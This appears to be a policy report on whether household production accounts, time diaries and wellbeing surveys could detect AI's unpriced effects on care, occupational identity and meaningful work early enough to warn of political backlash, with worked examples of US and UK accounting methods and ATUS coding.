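# Measuring AI's effects on care, identity and meaningful work before they turn into political backlash

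## What are AI's non-market effects, and what would count as an early warning?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is changing how people work, look after one another and run their homes. Economists usually track such changes through prices, wages and gross domestic product (GDP), the value of the goods and services a country produces, measured mostly by what buyers pay. But some of what people value has no price. A non-market welfare effect is a gain or loss in how well people live that does not pass through prices, wages or purchases.

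Governments have reason to care about AI's non-market effects for their own sake, and also because losses that nobody measures may go unnoticed until they cause a political backlash. Backlash here means organised political opposition, such as votes, protests or restrictive laws, by people who feel harmed. The word does not imply that they are wrong. Statisticians already collect data on unpaid work, how people spend their time and how satisfied they are with their lives. It is unclear whether any of these data would change early and clearly enough to warn of a backlash against AI.

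### Effects on care, identity and meaningful work

Suppose a father who spends half an hour each evening helping his daughter with her homework starts leaving this to a free chatbot. He gains time, and she may lose something or may get more patient help. GDP does not change either way. US GDP leaves out unpaid work like the father's, according to the US Bureau of Economic Analysis's *Household Production Economic Statistics*. Most people do not pay for the chatbot either. *Making AI Count* (Coyle and Poquiz, 2025) puts OpenAI's standard paid service at about 15.5 million subscribers in May 2025, against some 400 million weekly users.

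Even a statistic that included the father's half hour could show a loss as a gain, or the reverse. In routine services such as transcription, doing the job faster is a fair measure of doing it better. But Coyle and Nakamura argue in *Time Use, Productivity, and Household-centric Measurement of Welfare in the Digital Economy* that slower may be better in childcare or intensive-care nursing, because the time and attention are much of what the person receives.

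Occupational identity is the part of a person's sense of self that comes from their work. Coyle and Poquiz describe a newsroom in which AI drafts the routine articles and fewer editors check and refine them. A reporter who stays may keep her salary and title, and she will still count as a newspaper journalist under the UK's official classification of occupations. If she thought of herself as a writer, she has lost part of that identity, and payroll records don't show the loss. Coyle and Poquiz use the example to make a point about production statistics, but changes in identity go unrecorded in the same way.

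Meaningful work is work that the person doing it finds worthwhile, apart from the pay. The closest thing to a direct test of AI's effect on it is *Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). Conlon and Schwardmann recruited amateurs and creative professionals to design simple computer games with an AI coding agent, and paid them whatever other participants were willing to pay to play. Of these designers, 81% were at least moderately proud of their games. A random two-thirds were then shown an AI producing a game with no human input. The games they made afterwards were rated higher for fun, creativity and polish, but their pride in them fell by 0.14 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around their average). The drop is small and only just statistically significant, and enjoyment of the task did not change detectably, so the result is suggestive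 at most. If the effect is real, the usual market statistics would miss it, because they would record only the improvement in the games.

Gans (2026), in *Replaceable but Employed*, gives a theoretical reason to expect this. In his model, workers value producing something useful and the difference their own performance makes, as well as the wage. A machine that could do the task reduces that difference even if the employer never uses it, though the work remains just as useful. An employee can therefore keep their job and pay but lose part of what they valued about the work.

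Wages are a confusing measure of lost satisfaction at work. Coyle and Nakamura point out that the wage is only one of the things people get from paid work. If an hour's work brings a worker $30 in pay and satisfaction she values at $5, the hour is worth $35 to her. If the satisfaction disappears, she is $5 worse off, but the payroll still shows $30. In Gans's model, wages that adjust fully rise to compensate, because the job has become harder to fill, and an economist looking only at pay would see an improvement. If wages adjust only in part, workers bear some of the loss. This is a model, not a finding about actual payrolls, but it shows that flat or rising wages cannot rule out the harm.

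The same gap in the statistics can hide benefits as well as harms. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed 5,512 Korean workers and found that those who had used generative AI in the previous week reported spending 3.8% less time working as a result. Their reported output was almost uncorrelated with the time they saved (0.008). Suh and Oh conclude that workers mostly took the saved time as leisure on the job. Workers' own estimates of time saved are not very reliable, but if the conclusion is roughly right, productivity figures have so far left out this benefit.

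### Three established tools and three tests

Household production is the unpaid services people produce for themselves and others, such as cooking, cleaning and care. A household production account, also called a household satellite account, is an official estimate of the money value of those services, published alongside GDP. The BEA compiles one for the United States.

A time diary is a person's record of everything they did in one day, in order, and how long each activity took. The main American source of time diaries is the American Time Use Survey (ATUS), which has run continuously since 2003 for the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). BLS's *ATUS Overview* reports nearly 252,000 interviews by the end of 2024 and describes the survey as the only federal one to cover the full range of nonmarket activities.

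The OECD (2025), a club of mostly rich countries whose guidelines many statistical offices follow, divides what people report in wellbeing surveys into life evaluation (their overall rating of their life, usually from 0 to 10), affect (their feelings during a given moment, activity or day) and a sense that what they do is worthwhile. Britain's statistical office releases such figures every quarter, most recently in *Quarterly personal well-being statistics, August 2026* (ONS, 2026).

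Newer measures include records of what people use AI for and surveys about particular tasks. *LifeVal* (2026), for example, tests AI models on everyday personal tasks. Many such tasks have no comparable market wage, so the project included a survey of what 3,837 people said they would pay for help from an imaginary perfect digital assistant.

To serve as an early warning, any of these measures must be valid, sensitive and useful for forecasting. A measure is valid if it captures what it is meant to capture. Its sensitivity is how small a real change it can distinguish from chance, and how quickly. Its usefulness for forecasting depends on whether it changes before the political event and how long before (the lead time).

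Validity is hard to settle because people disagree about what to measure, and a valid measure of meaningful work is not automatically a valid measure of welfare, or vice versa. *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?* (Scripter, 2026) describes a common reply to worries about lost meaning, which is that people can find elsewhere, often in better activities, the goods they now get from work. If so, people could lose pride in their work without being worse off overall, and a job satisfaction survey would exaggerate the harm. If not, a question about life as a whole could still miss the loss, because a good marriage or a pay rise may hide it in the answer.

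Sensitivity is more tractable, because there is a formula for it. Suppose a statistical office surveys one sample of people this year and a fresh sample next year. The two averages will differ a little by luck alone, and the standard error of the difference describes how large such accidents typically are. The minimum detectable change is the smallest true change that surveys of a given size would usually reveal:

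minimum detectable change ≈ 2.8 × s × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

Here s is the standard deviation of people's answers, n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two samples, and everything after the 2.8 is the standard error. The 2.8 comes from two conventions. Researchers call a difference statistically significant at the 5% level when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, and they want an 80% chance (the study's "power") of getting a significant result when the change is real. Estimates vary around the true change, so a true change of exactly 1.96 standard errors would give a significant result only half the time. To raise that to 80%, the true change has to be about 0.84 standard errors larger, which brings the total to 2.8. The World Bank's *Back-of-the-envelope power calcs* uses 2.8, and *Why Estimates Below the Minimum Detectable Effect Can Be Statistically Significant*, from MDRC, an American organisation that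 evaluates social programmes, uses 2.83.

If life evaluation on the 0-to-10 scale has a standard deviation of 2 points, interviewing 5,000 people in each year gives a standard error of 0.04 points for the change between years and a minimum detectable change of about 0.11 points. With 2,000 people a year, the minimum detectable change rises to about 0.18 points. The OECD recommends at least 2,000 respondents and ideally 5,000 or more.

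Those numbers are favourable, since many surveys draw respondents in clusters, such as several households on one street, whose answers resemble each other. By the World Bank's rule of thumb, modest clustering adds about 40% to the minimum detectable change, which would raise it from 0.11 to 0.16. MDRC notes that an estimate about 70% as large as the minimum detectable change can still be statistically significant, though a survey will miss true changes of that size more often than it should.

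The larger difficulty is that a national average dilutes effects concentrated in a small group. If AI lowers life evaluation for one adult in ten and doesn't affect anyone else's, that tenth must fall by an average of 1.1 points before the national figure drops by 0.11. A survey office that knew who the tenth were could compare them with their counterparts a year earlier. With 500 such people in each sample, it could detect a fall of about 0.35 points among them. This comparison would be roughly three times as sensitive as the national average, without any extra interviews.

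### Linking a change to AI

Researchers usually decide where to look for AI's effects by estimating exposure, meaning how much of a person's job or activities AI could do or assist. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) uses the common definition that a task is exposed if AI could at least halve the time it takes at equal quality. Each task scores 1 if a general-purpose AI system can already achieve that speed-up, between 0 and 1 if the speed-up would need additional software or image understanding, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's exposure is the average of its tasks' scores, weighted by the time workers spend on each.

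An occupation's measured exposure depends heavily on how much credit is given to tasks that would need software nobody has built yet. If workers spend half their time on tasks a chatbot already speeds up and half on tasks that need unbuilt software, their occupation's exposure is 50%, 75% or 100%, depending on whether the second half gets no credit, half credit or full credit. Half credit is customary. Mouchel and colleagues argue that no data can settle which to use, and they show that the choice determines whether their index counts more or fewer exposed workers than the standard 2023 benchmark.

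*Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) treats exposure and use as complements, since records of use show what workers are doing with AI and exposure estimates show what they could be doing. Neither is a measure of harm, because an exposed worker may lose the job or just finish work earlier. Some evidence suggests, however, that exposure falls on work people like. For *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked 202 American workers to rate 171 tasks they knew well, then used language models to extend the ratings to 10,131 tasks. Workers tended to associate the more exposed tasks with creativity, happiness and freedom, and the less exposed ones with personal contact. This pattern is tentative, since most of the ratings are a model's imitation of workers' answers.

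Even a clear fall in an indicator among exposed workers would not show that AI caused it. The OECD recommends wellbeing measures partly because they capture the combined impact of events across many areas of life. This makes them useful for tracking how people are doing overall, but it also makes the effect of any one cause hard to isolate. If rents rise in the same year that AI spreads through offices, for example, either could contribute to a fall in wellbeing.

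The standard remedy is to compare the change among exposed people with the change among everyone else over the same period, so that whatever affects both groups equally cancels out. This reduces sensitivity only slightly in the worked example. With 500 exposed and 4,500 other respondents each year, the minimum detectable difference between the two groups' changes is about 0.37 points, compared with 0.35 for a change in the exposed group alone. But the comparison can mislead if rising rents, for example, affect exposed workers differently because they earn more or live in different cities. If the index puts the wrong people in the exposed group, the estimate of a real effect shrinks towards zero. Random assignment, as in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, removes the first problem, but the designers in that experiment spent under an hour on a job that ended with the study.

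The distinction between anticipated and experienced harm matters particularly for forecasting. Anticipated harm is what people expect from AI, and experienced harm is what has already reached them. The two can differ widely. Conlon and Schwardmann asked their designers to predict, for money, how their own games would sell against the AI's. Amateurs expected to win by 9 cents a game and professionals by 17 cents. Both groups lost, and they revised their forecasts as soon as they read the AI's idea for a game. Similarly, *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) interviewed freelancers in Bangladesh who find work through online platforms. Of the sixteen who described AI replacing workers, eleven described it as affecting other people, such as beginners or those in another trade.

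A survey that asks people about their own prospects may show little concern until shortly before the harm arrives. A survey that asks about AI's effect on society could show alarm years earlier, among people whose own lives have not changed. Either kind of harm could produce backlash, because voters can punish a government for something they fear as readily as for something they have suffered. If fear drives the backlash, a measure of experienced harm would give no warning, however valid and sensitive it was.

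Opposition to AI was already visible by late 2026, so part of the forecasting question is now whether any measure changed before that opposition emerged. The other part is whether a measure could indicate when the next wave will come and from whom. For that purpose, the older tools have an advantage over a newly designed survey because their records begin before most people had used a chatbot. Without such a baseline, it is difficult to say what has changed.

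## Would AI's help at home show up in household production accounts?

Household production accounts are an obvious place to look for AI's effects at home, because statisticians designed them to cover work that GDP leaves out. They also provide a long baseline, with BEA's US estimates starting in 1965 and the figures in the November 2026 release of ONS's *Household Satellite Account, UK* comparable back to 2005. Whether a family's use of AI would change these figures depends on what statisticians count as production and how they price it.

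### What counts as household production

Under the third-person test, statisticians count an activity as household production if the household could pay someone else to do it. Cooking dinner counts because a family could hire a cook, but watching a film doesn't because nobody else can enjoy it for you. In ONS's wording, which comes from economists writing in 1934 and 1977, the hired person must also be able to do the work "without changing their utility to the members of the household", meaning that the family gets the same benefit whoever does it.

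That condition is hard to apply to care. Gautham and Folbre (2026), in *Household Production Time and Inequality in Material Living Standards in the U.S.*, count reading to children, talking with them and helping with their homework, because paid childcare workers routinely do these things. But they accept that such activities are partly about the relationship, and that a parent who would gladly pay for a replacement during working hours might not want one at the weekend. They therefore interpret their totals as the value of equivalent market services, and make no claim about what parents get out of the time.

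The test also excludes some of the changes that people may care about most. If a man regularly talks over his day with a chatbot instead of his wife, this could matter a great deal to both of them, but the accounts would not change because conversation between spouses is not household production. Household paperwork clearly passes the test, because accountants, insurance brokers and travel agents do it for a living.

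ONS has already applied the test to self-driving cars. It counts unpaid use of them as household production because somebody still has to supervise the car. Once cars need no supervision, that reason will no longer apply, even though the journey will be just as useful to the passenger.

### How the United States prices unpaid work

BEA treats the household as a small firm that the family owns and that sells its services back to the family. It assumes that this imaginary firm makes no profit, so that whatever it sells is worth exactly what it costs to produce. In words, the formula that Bridgman (2026), in *Introducing Expanded Indicators in the U.S. Household Production Economic Statistics*, uses is:

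value of output = durables services + (hours × wage) + materials

Durables services are the yearly cost of using long-lasting goods such as cars, furniture and cookers. This cost is the wear on the goods plus the return the family could have earned by investing the money elsewhere. The hours come from the ATUS, and the wage is what household workers such as housekeepers and nannies earn. Materials are the goods the work uses up, mainly food, fuel and household supplies.

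Suppose someone spends an hour cooking dinner, the going wage is $15 an hour, the ingredients cost $10 and the cooker loses $1 of value through wear. The dinner is worth $26. Subtracting the ingredients leaves $16 of value added, the concept GDP uses. Bridgman prefers the $26 figure for comparing home cooking with eating out, since restaurant prices also cover ingredients.

The choice of wage matters more than anything else in the formula, because unpaid work uses a lot of time and little equipment. Bridgman, Dugan and colleagues (2012), in *Accounting for Household Production in the National Accounts, 1965–2010*, considered valuing each task at a specialist's wage, such as a chef's for cooking or a plumber's for fixing a tap. They rejected this because most people lack a plumber's skill and tools. They used a housekeeper's wage instead, which is probably too low. They considered it a reasonable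 lower bound, and it let them avoid valuing the extra benefit people get from looking after their own child or working in their own garden.

Another option is to value an hour of household work at what the person could have earned in that hour, which would make a surgeon's ironing worth more than a cleaner's. Gautham and Folbre use replacement wages instead, partly because they doubt that education raises people's productivity at home as much as it raises their pay.

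AI weakens the case against valuing household work at specialist wages, at least for paperwork. If an amateur with an AI assistant can prepare a tax return as well as an accountant, the difference in skill no longer justifies valuing that work at a housekeeper's wage. The existing method would then understate its value by more than it used to.

On BEA's method, household production added about $5.6 trillion in value in 2024, equal to 16% of extended GDP (GDP plus household production) and about 19% of ordinary GDP. GAO's *Unpaid Household Work*, a September 2026 report from the agency that audits federal spending for Congress, gives a similar figure of at least $5.6 to $6.0 trillion. Household production is a larger share of what people consume, making up 30% of extended consumption in 2024 with materials included, because households produce only things to consume, while GDP also covers investment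 and government services.

These shares have drifted down slowly from 18% and 33% in 2003. The mix of services has also been fairly stable, although meals now account for a somewhat larger share:

| Service | Share of household value added, 2003 | Share, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Meals | 20% | 24% |
| Housework | 19% | 19% |
| Household management | 16% | 18% |
| Transport | 18% | 16% |
| Childcare | 12% | 12% |
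| Shopping | 10% | 9% |
| Adult care | 4% | 3% |

Bridgman takes the stability as a sign that the household sector changed little in this period. That may be right, but online banking, smartphones and internet shopping spread during the same years. Those technologies either altered unpaid work very little or altered it in ways that don't show up in hours and wages. Both possibilities are discouraging for anyone hoping to detect AI's effects with the same account.

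### How the UK method differs

BEA uses the input method throughout, valuing unpaid work by the hours and materials that go into it. The output method counts the services produced, multiplies them by a market price, and subtracts the cost of the goods used up. ONS regards the output method as closer to how the main national accounts treat market services, but it uses both methods.

For cleaning, gardening and DIY, ONS multiplies hours by a wage, much as BEA does. For transport, it multiplies miles travelled by taxi prices. For laundry, it multiplies the number of washes by a price per wash. For meals, it starts from the weight and type of food that households buy, which it converts into calories. It estimates most childcare and adult care from hours of care received and the price of paid care.

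The difference between the methods is large even for a simple car journey. Suppose a woman takes half an hour to drive her father ten miles to a clinic. At a housekeeper's wage of $15 an hour, her time is worth $7.50, and BEA would add something for the car and fuel. At a taxi fare of $30, the trip is worth $30 less the cost of fuel. Transport is the most valuable service in the UK account, at £458 billion in 2024.

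ONS valued unpaid household services at £1.5 trillion in 2024, equivalent to 52% of GDP, and provisionally at £1.6 trillion in 2025. Much of the gap between the UK's 52% and the US's 19% must come from differences in method, because Britons probably do not perform nearly three times as much unpaid work as Americans relative to the size of their economy. Comparing levels between countries is therefore unwise.

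### An AI assistant takes over half the paperwork

Suppose a couple spends six hours a week on paperwork, such as paying bills, comparing insurance policies and filling in school forms. With an AI assistant, they do the same paperwork just as well in three hours.

The input method, at $15 an hour, cuts the value of the couple's paperwork from $90 a week to $45. The output method values the paperwork at what a bookkeeper would charge for the same job. If that is $150 a week, the value stays at $150 and the couple's productivity doubles from $25 to $50 an hour. Neither method puts any value on the three hours of leisure they have gained, which are the whole benefit.

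The input total also depends on what they do with the time. If they spend it cooking, the $45 comes back under another heading and the total is unchanged. If they spend it on paid work, GDP rises and household production stays down. A fall in the national total could therefore mean that AI has given families freer evenings, or that people are working longer hours for pay and neglecting things at home. Voters would feel very differently about these two outcomes, so the total alone would be a poor guide to whether a backlash was likely.

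Suppose instead that the couple still spend six hours on paperwork but get twice as much done, because the assistant helps them appeal a refused insurance claim and find a cheaper energy supplier. The input value stays at $90, and only the output method would show an improvement.

Economists can try to recover the missing productivity gain by estimating the quantity of household output separately from its price. Household output has no price of its own. Bridgman, Craig and Kanal (2022), in *Accounting for Household Production in the National Accounts*, assume that its price moves in proportion to the price of market substitutes, and they use a general price index for services. Paperwork in the US account uses almost no durables, so on this assumption the calculation reduces to:

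estimated output = hours × wage ÷ price of market substitutes

estimated output per hour = wage ÷ price of market substitutes

The hours cancel out, so estimated productivity at home depends on two market prices, the housekeeper's wage and the cost of buying the service. Halving the couple's paperwork time therefore cannot affect the estimate. The approach can still be informative over long periods. In *Home productivity*, Bridgman (2016) used imputed prices to estimate American household productivity from 1929 to 2010, and found steady growth after the Second World War and slower growth after the late 1970s. But the approach would miss a technology that spread through homes without changing the relevant market prices.

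The output method preserves the value of the couple's paperwork only as long as the market price holds. If AI also lets bookkeepers halve their charges, its measured value falls from $150 to $75 a week, although the couple get the same paperwork done as before. ONS partly avoids this problem by publishing volume figures for most services, in units such as miles or hours, next to the money values.

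### A household drops its accountant

AI could also lead people to do work at home that they now pay others to do. For example, a freelancer who pays an accountant $600 a year to do her taxes might instead do them herself in five hours with a free chatbot's help.

GDP falls by $600. Under the input method, household production rises by $75 (five hours at $15 an hour), so extended GDP falls by $525 even though the tax return is the same. Under the output method, household production rises by $600, the amount she would have paid for the return, so extended GDP does not change.

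The United Nations' *Guidance note on Unpaid Household Service Work* gives shifts of this kind as a main reason for having such accounts, since growth figures otherwise miss any work that moves between the market and the home. The example suggests that an account that values household work at housekeepers' wages captures only a small part of the shift when a professional used to do the work.

This problem predates AI. About a decade ago ONS noted that people had begun booking holidays online instead of through travel agents, and it expected banking, insurance and estate agency to make the same shift. It concluded that this work passes the third-person test and belongs in the account, and it planned to measure it with time-use data. The December 2025 edition still has no category for household paperwork. Helping an elderly relative with their finances can count as adult care, but doing one's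 own taxes is not listed. In the UK, the couple's paperwork would therefore add nothing to the official figures, either before or after they began using AI.

### What the accounts omit

The US account has a category for household management, worth $989 billion in 2024, but the category also covers gardening and repairs to homes and vehicles. The time-diary codes that Bridgman assigns to it include managing finances and planning but omit household mail and e-mail, so an hour spent arguing with an insurer by e-mail may not count.

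A more serious gap is that the accounts would omit the AI itself. Bridgman excludes personal computers from the durables that contribute to household production because people also use them for leisure. His materials consist of food, fuel and household supplies, so an AI subscription would not count as an input. It would still count as ordinary consumer spending, but a free chatbot would appear in neither set of figures.

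Bridgman argues that mistakes in allocating equipment are unlikely to matter much, since households use little of it compared with their time. That is reasonable for cookers and washing machines but less so for AI, which replaces the hours that make up most of the account. In the paperwork example, $45 of labour drops out of the formula and nothing is added under durables or materials, so the AI's contribution is left out.

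Neither country's account measures how well people do the work or whether they enjoy it. In the UK, the value of unpaid cooking fell from a peak of 8.1% of GDP during the pandemic to 4.4% in 2024, which ONS attributes largely to households consuming fewer calories. A family that used an AI meal planner to cook healthier and more varied dinners would add nothing to the figures unless the dinners also had more calories. If the family ate less as a result, the measured value of its cooking would fall.

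These omissions are mostly deliberate. The United Nations' *Measuring well-being* is a draft chapter for the 2025 System of National Accounts (SNA), the international rulebook for measuring GDP. It explains that national accounts measure the output of economic activity and not its outcomes, such as quality of life, and it places people's own reports of how they feel outside its scope. Household production accounts are therefore a reasonably valid measure of what their designers intended, the market value of unpaid services, but a much weaker measure of non-market welfare effects. If a parent stops cooking for the children, the total changes by the same amount whether the parent misses it or is relieved.

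### How much the accounts move

The pandemic is the best available test of how sensitive these accounts are, because it changed home life for almost everyone within weeks. Bridgman and colleagues found that the hours Americans spent on household production rose from 300 billion in 2019 to 308 billion in 2020, or by less than 3%. The household worker's wage rose much faster, from $10.93 to $12.71 an hour, so the value of those hours rose from about $3.3 trillion to $3.9 trillion. At the 2019 wage, it would have reached only $3.4 trillion.

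The largest recent jump in the account came mainly from higher wages for paid household help. Bridgman and colleagues believe the wage increase was real, and suggest that people may have valued a clean house more when they were stuck in it. They also acknowledge that quarantine rules may have distorted wages. Either way, the dollar total rose for a reason that had little to do with how much work people did at home.

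The small rise in hours came from more women being out of work, since women without jobs do about nine hours more unpaid work a week than employed women. Women with jobs and women without them each spent about as long on unpaid work as before, and the same was true of men, because extra cooking and cleaning offset the time people no longer spent on shopping and travel.

By the older method that Bridgman and colleagues used, the pandemic raised household production from 22% of ordinary GDP to 25%. Bridgman's newer series shows a modest, temporary rise. AI's effect on unpaid work would probably be harder to see. If AI cut the time spent on household management by a tenth nationwide, the value of household production would fall by about 1.8%, and its share of extended GDP would slip from 16% to about 15.8%. That is a generous assumption, because chatbots can't do physical chores such as mowing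 lawns. In 2020, the wage used to value household work moved the total by about nine times as much.

The UK account's headline figure also moved during the pandemic, mostly because GDP fell. In the December 2025 edition, unpaid services peaked at 66% of GDP in 2020, after several years at just over 60%, but ONS reports that their value rose only 2% between 2019 and 2020. Conversely, if AI raised GDP quickly, household production would shrink as a share of it even if nobody did anything differently at home.

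Revisions to the accounts are as large as many of the changes an analyst might look for. For the December 2025 edition, ONS raised its estimate for cleaning, gardening and DIY by up to 28% (for 2016) and cut its estimate for childcare by up to 9.4%. It cut the figure for making and mending clothes by up to 44%, although this service is too small to affect the total much. It also corrected an error that had understated the value of volunteering, raising that estimate by 20% to 33% in the affected years. The revisions partly cancelled out, and total value added rose by 2% on average and 6% at most.

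The November 2026 edition brought a bigger change. ONS changed its rules on which purchases count as inputs to unpaid work, which lowered value added, and revised the figures back to 2005. The earlier edition had valued unpaid services at £1.7 trillion in 2023, or 61% of GDP, and the new one put them at 52% in 2024. A warning system that compared each new figure with the last published one would have shown a one-year fall larger than the whole pandemic increase and raised a false alarm. Analysts can still follow a trend within one edition.

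Some parts of the account could hardly reflect a change in behaviour. ONS estimates laundry from the number of washes per household, which has been fairly stable, so the yearly figure mostly follows the number of households. If a machine began to fold and put away everyone's clothes, this estimate would not change.

### The case for the accounts

Despite these problems, the accounts have captured one large change in unpaid work. In 1965 American women averaged about 40 hours of household production a week and men about 14. By 2010, according to Bridgman and colleagues, women averaged 26 hours and men 17. Over the same period women moved into paid jobs, and GDP grew faster than total production because it counted their new jobs without subtracting the work they no longer did at home. The accounts correct this exaggeration, and could make a similar correction if AI moved work from the home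 to the market or back.

But it was slow to show that change. The figures for 1965 to 1999 rest on only five surveys, with straight-line estimates in between, so nobody could have used them to spot a turning point as it happened. Annual diaries since 2003 have helped, but BEA promises only periodic updates to the account itself.

International support for such accounts has also grown. In June 2025 the UN Economic and Social Council's *System of National Accounts 2025* (2025) recognised that the new edition links national accounts more closely to broader measures of wellbeing. The draft chapter on wellbeing treats unpaid household work as an extension outside the core accounts. Countries do not have to compile the extension, but the United Nations asks those that do to follow the same descriptions so that their figures are comparable.

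Bridgman's 2026 version of the US account follows the draft's list of seven services and is the first from BEA to value each one separately. The separate values make it more useful for policy. BEA's *Expanded Indicators in U.S. Household Production Statistics* gives the example of officials who want to support elder care and need to know how much of it families already provide.

The new version also pairs unpaid services with the market industries that sell similar ones, so economists could see work moving between an agency and the home. For example, households' share of administrative and support services for consumers fell from 91% in 2003 to 88% in 2024. The pairing would show some AI effects better than others. Travel agents belong to the industry group that Bridgman pairs with household management, so a switch from agents to AI trip planning could change this share. Accountants and tax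 preparers belong to professional services, which he does not pair with any unpaid service, so the freelancer's lost $600 would appear in a different part of the table from her five extra hours.

Researchers can also use these figures to study who benefits. Household production adds proportionally more to poorer families' incomes, because people at different incomes do fairly similar amounts of it, worth roughly the same in each home. Gautham and Folbre added its value to market income for American households between 1965 and 2018. In 1965 a household at the 90th percentile of the income distribution had about 6.2 times the market income of one at the 10th. With unpaid work included, the ratio was about 3.2. By 2018 the two ratios had risen to about 8.8 and 5.3.

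Unpaid work still narrows the gap, but by less than it used to, because it has lost value relative to market income. Gautham and Folbre find that once unpaid work is included, living standards near the bottom barely improved in over fifty years. The pattern holds under several ways of valuing the hours. Income statistics can miss such a slow loss, which is some reason to think that accounts like these could reveal an important trend that wages and prices hide. Applying the approach to AI would require care, because the input method values hours worked and would record poor families as poorer if AI saved them time on paperwork.

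Comparisons between places may also be more sensitive than national totals. During the 2007–2009 recession, total US unpaid work did not clearly respond to rising unemployment. But Bridgman and colleagues note that Aguiar, Hurst and Karabarbounis split the same time-diary data by state and found that unpaid work had risen more where the recession was worse. Economists could similarly look for AI's effects by comparing states with heavier and lighter AI use, allowing for other differences between them.

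### What would make the accounts register AI

The most useful change would be to value household management by its output. ONS already does this for transport and laundry, where it can count miles and washes. Paperwork as a whole has no obvious unit, but some of it can be counted. Tax authorities, for example, could count the returns that people file without a paid preparer, and statisticians could value each at the price of a professionally prepared one. The value of the freelancer's tax return would then move from the market to the household at $600 instead of $75. But this method would not capture errors, so an AI that made costly mistakes would look as productive as a good accountant.

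Counting AI among the inputs would be simpler. Bridgman already assigns half of vehicle use to household production, and he could split computers and AI subscriptions in a similar way. The proportion would be a guess until there was survey data on what people use AI for. He could value free chatbots at the price of the nearest paid service. The accounts would then show that households were producing with more technology and less labour, but not whether they were better off.

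ONS's *Measuring artificial intelligence in the UK economy using a thematic account* describes how it will compile an account of AI in the wider economy. If that work extended to AI in the home, it could supply the data on equipment and subscriptions that household production accounts lack. ONS would also need to add a paperwork category to its household account. The nine waves of time-use data it has collected since April 2020 could provide the hours for that category.

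Putting a value on freed time would be much more contentious. The economists Nordhaus and Tobin tried in the early 1970s, adding leisure, unpaid work and the services of household and government capital to the American national accounts. Their additions nearly doubled national output for 1965. With additions that large, the assumed value of an hour of leisure could easily affect the total more than any real change in how people live. Gautham and Folbre also leave leisure out because valuing it requires strict assumptions. Governments might do better to publish the hours separately from the wages used to price them. The couple's three free hours would then at least show up in the statistics, provided that time diaries can measure a change of that size.

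## What can time diaries detect about AI in daily life?

Time diaries can record freed time without putting a price on it. A diary covers all 24 hours, so if a couple with an AI assistant spend three fewer hours a week on paperwork, those hours must show up as something else, such as cooking, sleep, television or paid work. Diaries are also fairly reliable, because respondents only have to go through yesterday in order. People asked how often they usually see friends have to average many different weeks in their heads, as Rinderknecht, Negraia and colleagues (2023) point out in *Understanding the Growth of Solitary Leisure in the U.S., 1965–2018*.

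People seldom think of using AI as a separate activity, so it rarely gets its own entry in time diaries. The main American time-use survey also interviews too few people to detect small year-to-year changes.

### How an ATUS interview works

The Census Bureau conducts the ATUS by telephone for BLS. It selects from households that have just finished their last interview for the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey used to calculate the US unemployment rate. It randomly picks one person aged 15 or over from each household and interviews them once, about a day of the week chosen in advance. According to BLS's *American Time Use Survey* (2026), which reports the 2025 results, 10% of people are assigned each weekday and 25% each weekend day, so about half the diaries cover a Saturday or Sunday. Someone assigned a Monday is called on Tuesday, and interviewers may try again every Tuesday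 for up to eight weeks.

The diary runs from 4 a.m. on the chosen day to 4 a.m. the next day. For most activities, the interviewer asks how long the activity took, where the respondent was and who was with them. For sleeping and washing, the interviewer asks only about the time. If the respondent was doing two things at once, the interviewer asks which was the main one, and records the first one mentioned if the respondent can't choose. The survey drops the other activity, but the interviewer later asks when the respondent had a child under 13 in their care while doing something else.

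Coders then give each activity a six-digit number from a fixed list called the lexicon. Paying a bill is coded 020901, for household activities (02), household management (09) and financial management (01). The lexicon has 17 major categories, and BLS combines the detailed codes into the broader headings it publishes.

Suppose the wife in the couple with the AI assistant does the paperwork on Sunday evenings. She has a one-in-four chance of being assigned a Sunday. If she is assigned any other day, her diary will show no paperwork, and the Census Bureau won't interview her husband. Some users of the survey have urged BLS to interview everyone in the household. In a BLS memo, *Comments received in regulations.gov on the American Time Use Survey*, Woods and Denton (2025) reply that the budget does not allow it and that it would raise doubts about data quality. The ATUS can therefore compare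 men with women across the country, but it can't show whether AI has changed who does what within a marriage.

Most other countries that collect diaries do so every few years instead of continuously. Many European surveys ask people to record their day in ten-minute slots, with a separate column for a second activity. Britain's 2014–15 diary also had a column for whether the person was using a smartphone, tablet or computer. People fill in the ONS's newer online diary, which runs in occasional waves, themselves by choosing activities from a list. Some diaries also ask how people felt during each activity. A column for second activities or devices would catch some AI use that the ATUS misses, although a tick for "smartphone" would not show whether the person was using a chatbot or a map.

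### Where an hour with a chatbot goes

BLS's *American Time Use Survey (ATUS) Coding Rules* (2025) contain no rule for chatbots. The nearest is the rule for computers, which tells coders to record what the person was using the computer to do. BLS's *American Time Use Survey Activity Lexicon* (2025) treats voice assistants the same way. Making a shopping list on Alexa counts as household planning, and comparing car prices on Alexa counts as comparison shopping. Applied to AI, the existing rules would probably give these results:

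| What the respondent reports | Where the time goes |
|---|---|
| Doing taxes with a chatbot's help | Financial management |
| Planning a holiday with a chatbot | Household organisation and planning |
| Comparing products with a chatbot | Comparison shopping |
| Chatting online | Leisure computer use, which includes chat rooms |
| Texting an AI companion | Telephone calls, which include texting |
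| Instant messaging | Household e-mail and messages |
| Talking to someone while alone, with no mention of a phone | "Insufficient detail", a code for entries that coders can't classify |

Coding time by task rather than by tool is sensible for practical activities, because BLS wants to know how long Americans spend on their taxes, whatever tools they use. But if AI cuts the time for a tax return from four hours to two, the diary records the shorter time without the reason for it.

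Conversations with chatbots are harder to classify, because the code depends on the word the respondent uses. An hour with the same chatbot could be coded as leisure, telephone calls, household messages or the residual category. If the respondent refers to the chatbot by a human name, an interviewer might mistake it for a friend and record an hour of socialising. The lexicon's examples of leisure computer use still include checking MySpace but don't mention chatbots.

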